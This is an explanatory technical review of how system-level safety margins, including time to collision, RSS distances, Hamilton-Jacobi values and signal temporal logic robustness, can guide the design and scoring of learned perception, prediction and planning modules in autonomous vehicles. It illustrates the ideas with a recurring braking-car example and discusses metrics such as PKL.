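# Using safety and reliability metrics to guide the design of learned perception, prediction and planning modules

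## How an autonomy stack works and why module accuracy is not system safety

An autonomy stack is the chain of software modules that turns a machine's sensor data into motion. Self-driving cars, mobile robots and autonomous aircraft all run some version of it, usually with modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Engineers build several of these modules with machine learning, fitting them to recorded examples instead of writing out rules. They normally train and grade each learned module separately, perception on how well it finds objects and prediction on how closely it forecasts their paths. But safety is a property of the whole machine, and a better score for one module doesn't reliably make the machine safer. Engineers can instead measure or prove how safe the whole system is, trace that safety back to each module's errors, and use the result to set requirements, choose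 training losses (the quantities that training minimises) and select data.

### From sensors to steering

Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the vehicle's surroundings. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) calls this description a world model. It is typically a list of the road users and other movable objects near the vehicle. An entry can have the wrong position, speed or class, such as "cyclist" for a pedestrian. The list can also omit a real object or include a ghost, an object that does not exist. Machine learning is more established in perception than in the rest of the stack, and perception rarely consists of a single network. The typical vehicle architecture in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for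 Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight vision components, which feed further modules that merge their outputs and locate the vehicle on a map.

Prediction takes the tracked objects and the map and forecasts where each object will go over the next few seconds, often as several alternative paths with a probability for each. Engineers usually train this module too. Planning takes the objects, the forecasts and the route, and returns a trajectory for the vehicle. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The National Academies describe some planners that come from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and others that use conventional path search. They also describe controllers that are learned, conventional or a mixture of the two.

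Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, write the whole chain as a composition of functions:

u = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x)))

Here x is the true state of the world, u is the control command and each f is a module. Each module's error is the difference between its output and the correct output. The cost function C(u) depends only on the control command, so a module's error affects C(u) only through what later modules do with it.

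Many recent driving systems train perception, prediction and planning jointly, or "end to end", to improve the final plan. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this shift to the brittle interfaces of modular stacks, where a perception module may improve on a detection metric that has little to do with planning. Most of the influential end-to-end systems still keep internal representations of objects, maps and occupied space, so it still makes sense to ask how an error in one of them affects the plan. Joint training also doesn't guarantee safety, since the training objective may be to imitate a human driver's path, which includes no measure of safety.

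### A braking car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) in a straight lane with a stalled vehicle ahead. The brakes act 0.5 s after perception reports the stalled vehicle, and the car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m in that time. It then slows at 5 m/s², which takes another v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m, so it needs 50 m in total to stop. Perception delivers a new frame with an object list every 0.1 s, and at 20 m/s the car moves 2 m between frames.

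Suppose the stalled vehicle comes within sensor range at 60 m. If perception reports it at once, the car stops with 10 m to spare. The car travels 2 m during each missed frame, so missing the first five frames uses up the 10 m. If perception misses the first six, the car has only 48 m left and hits the vehicle at about 4.5 m/s. If it misses the first ten, the car hits the vehicle at 10 m/s.

Now suppose perception also misses a parked car that the autonomous car passed 30 m ago. Missing it for ten frames wouldn't change the plan. But some objects behind the car do matter. For example, a fast car 30 m back in the next lane would affect the plan as soon as the route required a lane change.

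### How engineers score each module

The standard score for object detection is average precision. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. The detector gives each reported object a confidence score, and lowering the confidence threshold for reporting raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall as the threshold varies.

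The definition of a correct detection is a convention. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) introduced *nuScenes*, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They count a detection as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the real object's centre on the ground plane. They compute average precision at thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, leaving out the parts of the precision-recall curve where either value is below 10%, and average the results over the thresholds and ten object classes.

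For prediction the usual scores are displacement errors. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, which introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, let a model offer K alternative forecasts of an object's path over eight seconds. The minimum average displacement error is the distance between forecast and true position, averaged over the T time steps, for whichever forecast came closest:

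minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖true positionₜ − forecastₖ,ₜ‖

The minimum final displacement error does the same for the last time step alone. A model does well on both scores if just one of its K guesses is good. But which guess that is isn't known when the planner has to act, so the planner may brake or swerve for one of the others.

Ettinger and colleagues also gave prediction models clean inputs. They produced the object tracks after the drives, using more computing power than a car can carry and later frames as well as earlier ones. This is sensible for studying how road users behave, but the score doesn't measure how a model would perform on the noisier object list that a perception module supplies on the road.

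### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

All of these scores come from open-loop evaluation, in which engineers run a module on recorded data and its outputs don't affect the data that follows. In closed-loop evaluation, in a simulator or on a real road, the system's actions change what it senses next. In a recording of the braking example, the human driver saw the stalled vehicle and slowed down, so the next frame comes from a slower car even if the software missed the vehicle. The miss counts as only one error. In a closed-loop test, the same miss leaves the brakes off, and by the next frame the car is 2 m closer and still at full speed.

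Researchers rely on open-loop tests because they are easy to run and repeat. But *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that these tests don't measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or recovery from mistakes. Guan and colleagues add that a good manoeuvre often scores poorly in open-loop tests because the human driver chose a different one. Closed-loop scores also have a weakness, since they depend on details of the controller and the simulator.

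Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, used published results for seven systems to compare displacement from the human driver's path with a closed-loop driving score in CARLA, a driving simulator. UniAD had the smallest displacement (0.73) but the second-worst driving score (37.7 out of 100). Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score (65.9) with a displacement of 0.92. If displacement predicted the driving score well, the rank correlation would be near −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36, which is indistinguishable from chance with seven systems, but the seven pairs they print give about −0.14.

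The newer NAVSIM benchmark uses an open-loop score that tracks closed-loop driving much better than older metrics do. It replays recorded traffic but checks each planned trajectory for collisions, leaving the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and closed-loop performance across eight systems. The sample is small, and the systems differ in training data and design as well as in quality. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the older metrics' weakness comes from what they measure, and that open-loop testing can be informative when the score reflects the consequences of a planned trajectory.

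A closed-loop test doesn't automatically measure safety either. The driving score in this comparison multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 0.50. A run that hits one pedestrian but finishes the route with no other infraction therefore receives half the maximum score. Among the eight systems, SafeDrive had the best results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and maintaining a long time to collision, but it ranked fifth on driving score.

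### The case for starting from the whole system

Learned modules will always make errors, so it matters which errors they make. The National Academies say that learned perception "will never be perfect". Distant objects are ambiguous in an image, especially in fog or low light, and training data have gaps and labelling mistakes. Learning also favours common cases over rare ones, and it can pick up accidental patterns in the data. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. More data and larger models can reduce errors, and the choice of metric would stop mattering if a module became perfect, since it would then be perfect on any metric. But no amount of training lets a camera see around a corner, so some errors will remain.

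Errors of equal size can have different consequences. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a motor that keeps a pendulum upright, using a camera to estimate its angle. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side. If the estimate is 0.2 radians too high, the controller still pushes the pendulum back towards the vertical. If it is 0.2 radians too low, the pendulum appears upright, so the controller applies no torque and the pendulum keeps falling. For traffic, *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) contrasts missing a parked car far away with missing a car that is braking hard just in front.

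A standard loss or score assigns such errors the same value. In the pendulum example, the squared error in the angle is 0.04 either way. Average precision likewise counts the stalled vehicle ahead of the braking car and the parked one behind it as one missed object each. Engineers can adjust the metric by hand, and *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) includes a version of average precision that gives nearby objects more weight. This helps with the distant parked car, but it doesn't distinguish an object 30 m ahead from one 30 m behind. Their importance depends on where the car is going, and a metric that compares detections with labels doesn't include that information.

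Making each module more reliable isn't enough to make the car safe either, a point that *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi et al., 2022) takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Suppose the braking car's perception module must report every stalled vehicle by the time it is 45 m away, and always does, and the brakes always deliver their specified 5 m/s². The car needs 50 m to stop, so it can still crash every time even though both modules meet their specifications.

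None of this is specific to deep learning. In the 1990s Robert Haralick urged computer-vision researchers to work out how errors propagate through a chain of algorithms, and around 2000 Greiffenhagen and colleagues did this for a video surveillance system.

### A design cycle in four steps

Put into practice, the approach is a loop that engineers go round more than once.

1. State a safety requirement for the system. For the braking car it might be "stop before reaching any stationary object in the lane". Since no stack achieves this without exception, engineers usually attach a probability. Deglurkar and colleagues use the form P(C(u) > c) < α: the chance that the cost exceeds a threshold c must stay below α, and the designer picks both numbers. With impact speed as the cost and c = 0, α is the tolerated chance of any collision.
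2. Measure or verify the margin, meaning how far the system is from violating the requirement. Here a convenient margin is the distance left when the car has stopped, 10 m if perception reports the stalled vehicle at 60 m. Other margins count seconds or probabilities.
3. Attribute lost margin to module errors. If the car stops with only 4 m to spare, engineers can rerun the scenario with a perfect object list in place of perception's output. If the 10 m comes back, perception cost the car 6 m, which is three missed frames.
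4. Change the module and check the whole system again.

Conventional safety engineering also derives requirements from hazards and then verifies that the system meets them. The National Academies point out that a learned module differs because its specification is a set of training examples. Engineers change its behaviour by changing the data or the loss, and they have only limited control over what else changes.

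The change may also belong in a different module from the one that erred. At 15 m/s the car needs 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 m to stop. The ten missed frames that caused a 10 m/s impact now use up only 15 m of a 30 m margin, so the car stops in time even though the perception module is no better.

Retesting the whole system after a repair helps catch new hazards that the repair creates. For example, engineers could make perception report the stalled vehicle sooner by lowering its confidence threshold. But the module would then also report more objects that aren't there, and the car would sometimes brake hard when the road ahead was clear, endangering a driver following close behind.

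## Safety margins and reliability: what is measured and what "verified" means

To judge whether earlier detections are worth the extra false alarms, engineers must choose which distance or time to measure and how certain they need to be of it. The common safety margins differ mainly in what they assume the car and other road users will do next. From here on, we assume the stalled vehicle comes into view at 62 m. The car still needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, which leaves 12 m to spare.

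### Time to collision and the RSS distance

Time to collision is the gap d to the vehicle ahead, divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

TTC = d / (v_rear − v_front)

If the gap isn't closing, the time to collision is infinite, even for a car following 2 m behind another. For the braking car it is 62/20 = 3.1 s. The formula needs only an object list, but it assumes that both vehicles keep their current speeds and doesn't account for how well the rear one can brake. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 31 m from a stopped vehicle, has 3.1 s and needs only 15 m to stop. At 30 m/s and 93 m away, it also has 3.1 s but needs 105 m, so it will crash if it can't steer away.

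Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-Driving Cars* (2017), includes braking. It is a set of driving rules, one of which sets a minimum following distance:

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)}

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at no more than a until it responds and then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at no more than B. It covers the worst case within these limits. The margin is d − d_min.

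With a = 0 and a stalled vehicle in front, the required distance is again 50 m. If the car might accelerate at 2 m/s² during its half-second response, the distance rises to 54.35 m and the margin falls to about 7.7 m. For a front car moving at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s², the required gap is only 29.35 m, because the front car also needs 25 m to stop. The rule protects the rear car only while everyone stays within the assumed limits. More conservative limits cover more cases but lengthen the gap, and other drivers may then cut into it.

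### Scoring a whole requirement

Some requirements combine several conditions over time, such as "never touch another vehicle, and eventually reach the exit". Engineers can write these in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Each statement then has a robustness value, which they calculate from a recorded or simulated run with a few rules:

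- A basic condition g ≥ 0 has the value g at each moment, and "not" reverses the sign.
- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" takes the larger.
- "Always A" takes the smallest value of A over the period in question, and "eventually A" takes the largest.

A run met the requirement if its robustness is positive and violated it if its robustness is negative. For "always keep a gap of at least zero", the robustness is the smallest gap during the run, minₜ d(t), which is 12 m for the braking car.

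The rules don't account for units. Suppose the requirement is "never touch the vehicle and never brake harder than 6 m/s²". If the first part has a value of 12 (metres) and the second a value of 1 (metre per second squared), the whole requirement has a value of 1, the smaller of the two. The comfort limit determines the score only because of the units. Engineers therefore have to rescale the parts before comparing runs, and choosing the scale means judging how much each part matters.

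### Hamilton-Jacobi value functions

Robustness describes a run that has already happened. A Hamilton-Jacobi value function instead gives, for every state, the best margin the car could still keep from there on. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from failure in state x, with negative values for failure itself. Then

V(x) = max over controls of [minₜ ℓ(x(t))]

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) calculates this value for a vehicle approaching a wall as the distance to the wall minus the braking distance v²/(2a). For the braking car, also subtracting the distance travelled during its reaction time gives V = d − 0.5v − v²/10, which is 12 m when the stalled vehicle first comes into view. At the same speed with 45 m left, the value is −5 m, so the car can no longer avoid a collision by braking, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

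When other road users move, the calculation becomes a game between two players. Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, write it as

∂V/∂t + min{0, max_A min_B ∇V · f(x, u_A, u_B)} = 0, with V(x, 0) = ℓ(x)

Player A is the autonomous car and player B is the other vehicle. The function f describes how their joint state x changes under their controls u_A and u_B. At each instant, A picks the control that raises the value most, and B responds with the one that lowers it most. The minimum with zero makes V keep the lowest margin reached along the way, so passing close to an obstacle gives a low value even if the road beyond it is clear. Time runs backwards from zero, so V(x, −2) covers the next two seconds.

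A positive value means that A can avoid a collision over this period whatever B does within its control limits. A negative value means that B can force one. It doesn't mean that a collision is likely, since most drivers aren't trying to cause one. (Some papers reverse the signs.)

The sign may also matter in court. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act that says what an automated vehicle must do when damage is unavoidable, and argues that someone then has to determine formally whether a collision was avoidable.

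The table compares the four margins for the braking car. The first three rows are values when the stalled vehicle comes into view, and the last is the result of the whole run.

| Margin | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Brakes at 4 m/s² | 5 m/s², three missed frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 3.1 s | 3.1 s | 3.1 s |
| RSS margin (a = 2 m/s²) | 7.7 m | −3.4 m | 7.7 m |
| Hamilton-Jacobi value | 12 m | 2 m | 12 m |
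| Robustness of "always gap ≥ 0" | 12 m | 2 m | 6 m |

Time to collision does not account for the weaker brakes. The last column helps attribute errors. According to the value function, the car could have kept 12 m. It kept 6 m in the run, so the stack lost the other 6 m.

This works only if engineers compute the value from the true positions. If they use the car's own object list, the calculation leaves out any vehicle the car missed, and the value looks excellent. Derajić turns this into a condition on sensing, which requires obstacles that the robot hasn't yet perceived to be far enough away for it to avoid them once they appear. With a 62 m view, the braking car can meet this condition only up to about 22.5 m/s. Above that speed, no improvement in detection accuracy would be enough.

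### Fitting the assumptions to driving data

Assuming a worst-case opponent makes the value function very conservative. Leung and colleagues note that it would rate cars driving side by side in adjacent lanes as unsafe, since either could swerve. They use driving data to narrow the assumptions about what the other driver might do, then solve the game under those limits, so the value function still comes from the equation.

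Leung and colleagues assume that reasonable drivers don't enter states from which they couldn't avoid a collision. Such drivers approach an obstacle more slowly as the gap shrinks. The paper describes the permitted rate of approach with a control barrier function, a formula that limits how quickly a safety margin may fall. Leung and colleagues fit its parameters to a highway traffic-weaving dataset so that the recorded controls satisfy the limit, with small penalties that stop the limit from being looser than the data require. The method needs only examples of safe driving, which helps because recorded collisions are rare.

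In the new game, the other driver chooses the worst of its "responsible" controls, meaning those that leave the autonomous car some control that also respects the limit. The other driver moves first, which Leung and colleagues prove is the more cautious order, since the autonomous car must then satisfy whatever part of the limit remains.

Over a two-second horizon, the worst-case game labelled 10.92% of the states on the grid unsafe, and the fitted version labelled 9.77% unsafe. States that the fitted version labelled unsafe but the worst-case game labelled safe made up only 0.15% of the grid. That share was 2.52% when both cars were assumed to brake fully, and 2.79% when both were assumed to hold their velocity.

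Leung and colleagues then scored recorded traffic from a Los Angeles highway, in which no collisions occurred. The lowest value was −0.38 in the worst-case game, −0.37 in the fitted one and +0.13 under the full-braking assumption. The fitted limits therefore gave almost the same result as the worst-case game in the closest encounters, where a less cautious margin would matter most. The recordings cannot establish which set of assumptions is right, because a negative value can occur without a collision. The assurance also applies only while drivers stay within the fitted limits.

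### Safety and reliability

Safety is freedom from harm, while reliability is the probability of operating without failure for a given time under given conditions. A car that never leaves its garage is very safe but useless as transport. A car whose main computer crashes every ten minutes is unreliable, but it may still be safe if a backup always takes over and stops it in a sensible place. Its safety then depends on the backup not failing at the same time as the main computer.

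A module can also be reliable on average and still be dangerous if its failures are concentrated in the situations where they do the most harm. Suppose a detector finds 99.9% of a million objects in ordinary traffic, but the thousand it misses include all 50 of the lorries stalled across a lane.

Averages per frame are also misleading, because misses tend to cluster. Successive frames show nearly the same picture, so a lorry that the detector misses in one frame is likely to be missed in the next. At 62 m, the car can still avoid a collision after six missed frames, but not after seven. If the detector missed 1% of frames and the misses were independent, the chance of seven in a row would be 0.01⁷, or one in a hundred trillion. Clustering makes the chance higher. The relevant measure of reliability is the chance, per encounter, that the detector reports the vehicle in time, and engineers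 can't derive it from the per-frame rate without knowing how misses cluster.

### What road mileage can show

The most direct evidence of safety would be a record of driving without serious crashes. The difficulty is that fatal crashes are rare per mile. Take 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate on American roads in the 2010s. If a fleet's true rate is λ deaths per mile and crashes are independent, the chance of driving m miles without a death is e^(−λm). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, this chance must be at most 5% at that rate:

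m = ln(20)/λ = 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance, roughly 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Zhao and colleagues cite a much larger figure from the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, tens of billions of miles, for acceptable safety across all scenarios. They also warn that mileage can be misleading, because repeated trips on quiet highways add little evidence of safety. It isn't settled how much testing developers must repeat after each software update.

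Crashes with injuries are much more common than fatal ones, so a fleet can produce useful figures for them sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied their own company's driverless taxis up to January 2025 in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark. This is substantial evidence about injuries, but it can't settle whether the taxis cause fewer deaths. At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would average about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles and would have a 54% chance of recording none.

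Even with a much longer record, engineers couldn't tell from the crash rate which module to change. Suppose the braking car hits the stalled vehicle at 4.5 m/s. Perception may have missed seven frames, the planner may have responded 0.7 s late, or the brakes may have delivered 3.65 m/s² instead of 5. Any one of these faults produces the same impact speed. The crash rate combines all these cases with crashes in which another driver was at fault. To separate them, engineers need each module's logs and a way to rerun the encounter with one fault removed. Crashes are also too few to train on, and they exclude near misses in which a module erred but the safety margin prevented a crash.

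### Three senses of "verified"

Engineers use "verified" for claims of different strengths. The strongest is a proof about a model, followed by a statistical bound and then an estimate from simulation.

A proof over a model covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tested. For the braking car, simple arithmetic shows that the car stops in time if perception reports the vehicle at 50 m or more, the speed is at most 20 m/s, the delay is at most 0.5 s and the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s². If perception reports the vehicle at 62 m, the proof guarantees a margin of 12 m.

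If the road is wet and allows braking at only 4 m/s², the car needs 10 + 50 = 60 m to stop. The 12 m margin shrinks to 2 m, which is enough for one missed frame instead of six. Below about 3.85 m/s², the car crashes even if perception is perfect. The proof is still valid, but its braking assumption is false on this road. Engineers can fix this by assuming 4 m/s² throughout, but they must then require more of perception or lower the car's speed.

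**Statistical bound.** Suppose engineers run 300 independent trials on real roads, drawn at random from the conditions in which the car will operate, and the car stops every time. They can then say with 95% confidence that it fails to stop in fewer than 1% of such encounters. They need no model of the brakes, since the trials used the real ones. But the bound doesn't rule out failures, and it holds only for conditions like those sampled. If all the trials took place in a dry summer, it doesn't cover wet roads. Conformal prediction gives bounds of this kind on a module's errors.

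The reported margin also depends on the choice of statistic. If one road in twenty is wet, the average margin is 11.5 m, which looks comfortable, but the conditional value at risk (the average over a chosen worst share of cases) is 2 m for the worst 5%.

A simulation estimate comes from running the encounter, say, 10,000 times in a simulator and counting collisions. If the runs are random, the count also gives a statistical bound, but only on the collision rate in the simulator. A simulator that always applies braking of 5 m/s² would produce no collisions at 62 m, however many times it was run. Some simulated collisions are also not evidence of a fault in the software. If the vehicle first appears at 45 m and there is no room to swerve, no software stack could stop in time, and Zhao and colleagues note that testers have to confirm separately that such a scenario was infeasible.

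This ranking orders claims by how much they cover if their assumptions hold. In their comparison of methods, Zhao and colleagues give almost the reverse order for realism, with road tests first, simulation next and formal models last. A proof about a poor model can therefore be less informative about safety than a modest bound measured on relevant roads. It makes sense to combine proofs with road tests, for example by proving that the car stops whenever braking exceeds 4 m/s² and then measuring how often real roads allow less.

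### When the value function is itself learned

Engineers usually solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid of states, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six variables. Each solution also holds for only one arrangement of obstacles, so engineers must recompute it when the object list changes. Researchers have therefore recently trained neural networks to approximate the value function.

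*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. DeepReach penalises the network for violating the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states. For a small car on a race track with five state variables, the paper uses 16,000 such samples per training step, and another 4,000 to match the known value at time zero. Reinforcement learning can approximate the function from a simulator alone, without the equations of motion. *Geometry-Evolving Barrier Functions for Safety Evaluation in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Belardinelli and Abate, 2026) tracks the value and its local shape along a single trajectory instead of using a global function. This takes much less computation but doesn't cover other states.

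A low training error doesn't make a learned function safe to rely on. Derajić points out that even a small bias can move the boundary between positive and negative values. If a network estimates the braking car's stopping distance as 45 m instead of 50 m, then at 47 m it returns +2 m when the true value is −3 m.

Derajić addresses this by having the network learn only the amount to subtract from the distance to the obstacle, and by forcing that amount to be zero or more. The network then can't label a state inside a known obstacle as safe, however badly it has learned. It can still underestimate the stopping distance, as in the example.

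To obtain a guarantee, engineers have to check the finished network over its whole domain. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, require two conditions:

1. Every state that the network labels safe satisfies the safety requirement now.
2. From every such state, a fixed backup controller leads to a next state that the network also labels safe.

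If both hold, a system that starts in a safe state can stay safe indefinitely. At each step, a monitor lets the normal controller act if the next state would still be safe, and otherwise switches to the backup.

Clement and colleagues check the conditions with mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method that either proves them or returns a state that breaks one. The worst-case computing time rises steeply with the size of the network, and the check can end without an answer. Earlier training methods looked for violations with local searches, which can miss whole regions of violations and so trigger slow exact checks too early. Clement and colleagues use randomised decision trees to map these regions and retrain on samples from them. The mapping only guides the training, and the guarantee still comes from the exact check. They report faster certification on all their benchmarks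 and no safety violations in experiments with a small racing car.

That guarantee is proved for a model of the vehicle that is also learned, a neural network that approximates how the vehicle moves under the backup controller. The theorem assumes that this network matches the real vehicle exactly throughout the safe region. The racing car experiments support this assumption on the tracks tested, but they don't prove it. For the braking car, a certificate checked against a model of dry-road braking could approve a first sighting at 55 m, but the car would need 60 m on a road that allows a deceleration of only 4 m/s².

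## Scoring a module by the consequences of its errors

A safety margin describes the whole car, so engineers must still work out which perception or prediction errors reduce it. They can run the complete stack through many scenarios with one module swapped, but this is slow. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, testing one detector in a driving simulator took three days on a single graphics card, while scoring it on logged data took about four minutes. Researchers have therefore proposed consequence-weighted metrics, which score a module on recorded data but weight each error by its likely effect on the car. Estimating that effect requires a model of how the car would respond, and the metrics differ mainly in what they use as that model.

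### Comparing plans with PKL

To compute their metric, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), Philion and colleagues run the same planner twice on each recorded scene, once with the true objects and once with the objects the detector reported. They then measure how much the two plans differ.

The planner is a neural network that returns probabilities instead of a single path. For a series of moments over roughly the next four seconds, it gives the probability that the car will be in each cell of a grid around its current position. The KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

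D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the probability of cell x given the true objects, and Q(x) is its probability given the detected ones. PKL sums the divergences over all the future moments, and engineers average the result over many scenes. A perfect detector scores zero, and higher scores are worse.

A simplified planner for the braking car has only two possible positions three seconds ahead, one reached by braking and the other by carrying on. The planner might give braking a probability of 95% when the stalled vehicle is in the object list and 10% when it is missing. The divergence is then 0.95 ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.90), or about 2.0. If perception instead misses the parked car behind, the planner still gives braking 95%, so the divergence is zero.

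Philion and colleagues trained their planner to predict where cars in nuScenes went, using the map and the objects from the previous two seconds. The training data contained about 1.2 million car trajectories. The planner's most probable cell was correct only 19% of the time and was 1.27 m from the true position on average. The calculation also assumes that other road users don't react to the car during the forecast.

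Even so, PKL responds to context in ways that standard scores don't. Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene and varied which five. The nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with measures of position, size, heading and speed error, stayed roughly constant, but PKL rose when the missing vehicles were closer or faster. In a separate test, they showed crowd workers pairs of error sets that the two metrics ranked differently, and asked which set was more dangerous. Across 75 scenes, 79% of the 730 responses matched PKL's ranking. These responses are evidence about people's intuitions rather than about crashes, and some of the workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

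A more basic problem is that PKL measures how much the plan changes, not how dangerous the change is. Suppose perception reports a phantom vehicle on a clear road, which raises the probability of braking from 10% to 95%. In the simplified example, the divergence is 0.10 ln(0.10/0.95) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.4, slightly worse than the score for missing a real stalled vehicle. Braking unnecessarily can cause a rear-end collision, but driving into a stationary vehicle at full speed is usually worse.

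PKL depends on a planner, so it also varies with how hard the planning is. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) calculated PKL for all submissions to the nuScenes detection challenge. For the MEGVII detector, average precision fell from 0.53 over all scenes to 0.37 at night, but PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30. Guo and colleagues suggest that night scenes contain fewer objects, which makes planning easier. When they placed a ring of phantom cars 3 m from the vehicle, PKL was about 217 with ten cars but only 179 with thirty, possibly because the planner no longer searched for a way through.

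Rankings can also depend on the confidence threshold, since PKL uses only the detections above it. With the threshold for cars at 0.2, MEGVII scored 0.85 and another detector, Noah, scored 0.93 (lower is better). At 0.3, Noah was ahead, with 0.71 to MEGVII's 0.77. Engineers therefore have to choose a threshold for each detector before comparing them with PKL.

### Replacing the planner with a cost function

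*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) argues against tying a metric to one planner. If PKL gets worse, engineers can't easily tell whether the detector is at fault or whether a better planner would have coped with the same errors. Some detectors may also suit some planners better than others. The paper adds that real vehicles use conventional planners more often than neural ones.

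They use a planning cost instead, since many different planners can minimise the same cost. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write the cost as a weighted sum of terms, such as distance from the lane centre, control effort and closeness to other road users, both now and in the forecast.
2. Fit the weights to recorded human driving, so that small changes to the human's path would raise the cost.
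3. Calculate how steeply the cost changes when each road user's predicted position moves. The size of this gradient, g, is the planning sensitivity.
4. Multiply each road user's ordinary prediction error by a factor that grows with g, and average over all road users.

One possible factor for road user a is 1 + gₐ/Σg, where the sum covers all road users in the scene. The factor is then about 1 for a pedestrian walking away on the pavement and can be almost 2 for a car merging just ahead.

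Ivanovic and Pavone give the example of a simulated head-on encounter. Two forecasts of the other vehicle's path had the same average displacement error, but one veered into the car's path and had a sensitivity of 0.90, while the other steered away and had a sensitivity of 0.21. The true path had a sensitivity of 0.57. In this example, they weighted each forecast's error by 1 + max(0, g − g_true), where g is the forecast's sensitivity and g_true is the true path's. The weights are 1.33 and 1, so the first error counts a third more than the second, although the paper reports a difference of 25%.

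But the second forecast may be more dangerous. It puts the oncoming vehicle farther out of the way than it will be, so a planner might not avoid the vehicle in time, while the first forecast leads to an unnecessary manoeuvre. The general problem is that the method calculates the gradient at the predicted position. If a prediction module wrongly places an approaching car well out of the way, the gradient there is small, so the error gets little extra weight.

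On nuScenes, minimising the fitted cost reproduced the recorded human paths fairly well. The largest error in each scene averaged about 0.6 to 0.7 m in each direction. Ivanovic and Pavone also found that the prediction model Trajectron++ made its most accurate single forecasts for the vehicles with the greatest planning sensitivity. They claim that their metrics better estimate closed-loop performance, but their experiments don't compare the metrics with closed-loop results.

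### Using geometry and motion

The other metrics use positions, speeds and assumptions about how vehicles move. They are easier to compute and compare, but they include less information about what a particular car would do.

**Support distance error.** Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, measure errors in the parts of an object's boundary that matter for steering and braking. They draw one line through the car along its heading and another at right angles to it. For each object, they find the shortest distance from its boundary to each line, first with the true shape and then with the detected shape. The support distance error is the larger of the two differences:

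SDE = max(|lateral error|, |longitudinal error|)

If perception places the rear of the stalled vehicle 1.5 m too far away, the SDE is 1.5 m and the braking car stops with 10.5 m to spare instead of 12 m. If perception places it 1.5 m too close, the SDE is the same, but the car stops early. The two errors have opposite signs, but the SDE takes their absolute values and so doesn't distinguish them.

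Deng and colleagues can also measure how an error will matter later. They move the detected shape along the object's true path and repeat the calculation from the car's position t seconds into the recording. They normally use the path the car drove, though engineers can supply a planned one. Either way, the calculation doesn't include any change of course the error would cause.

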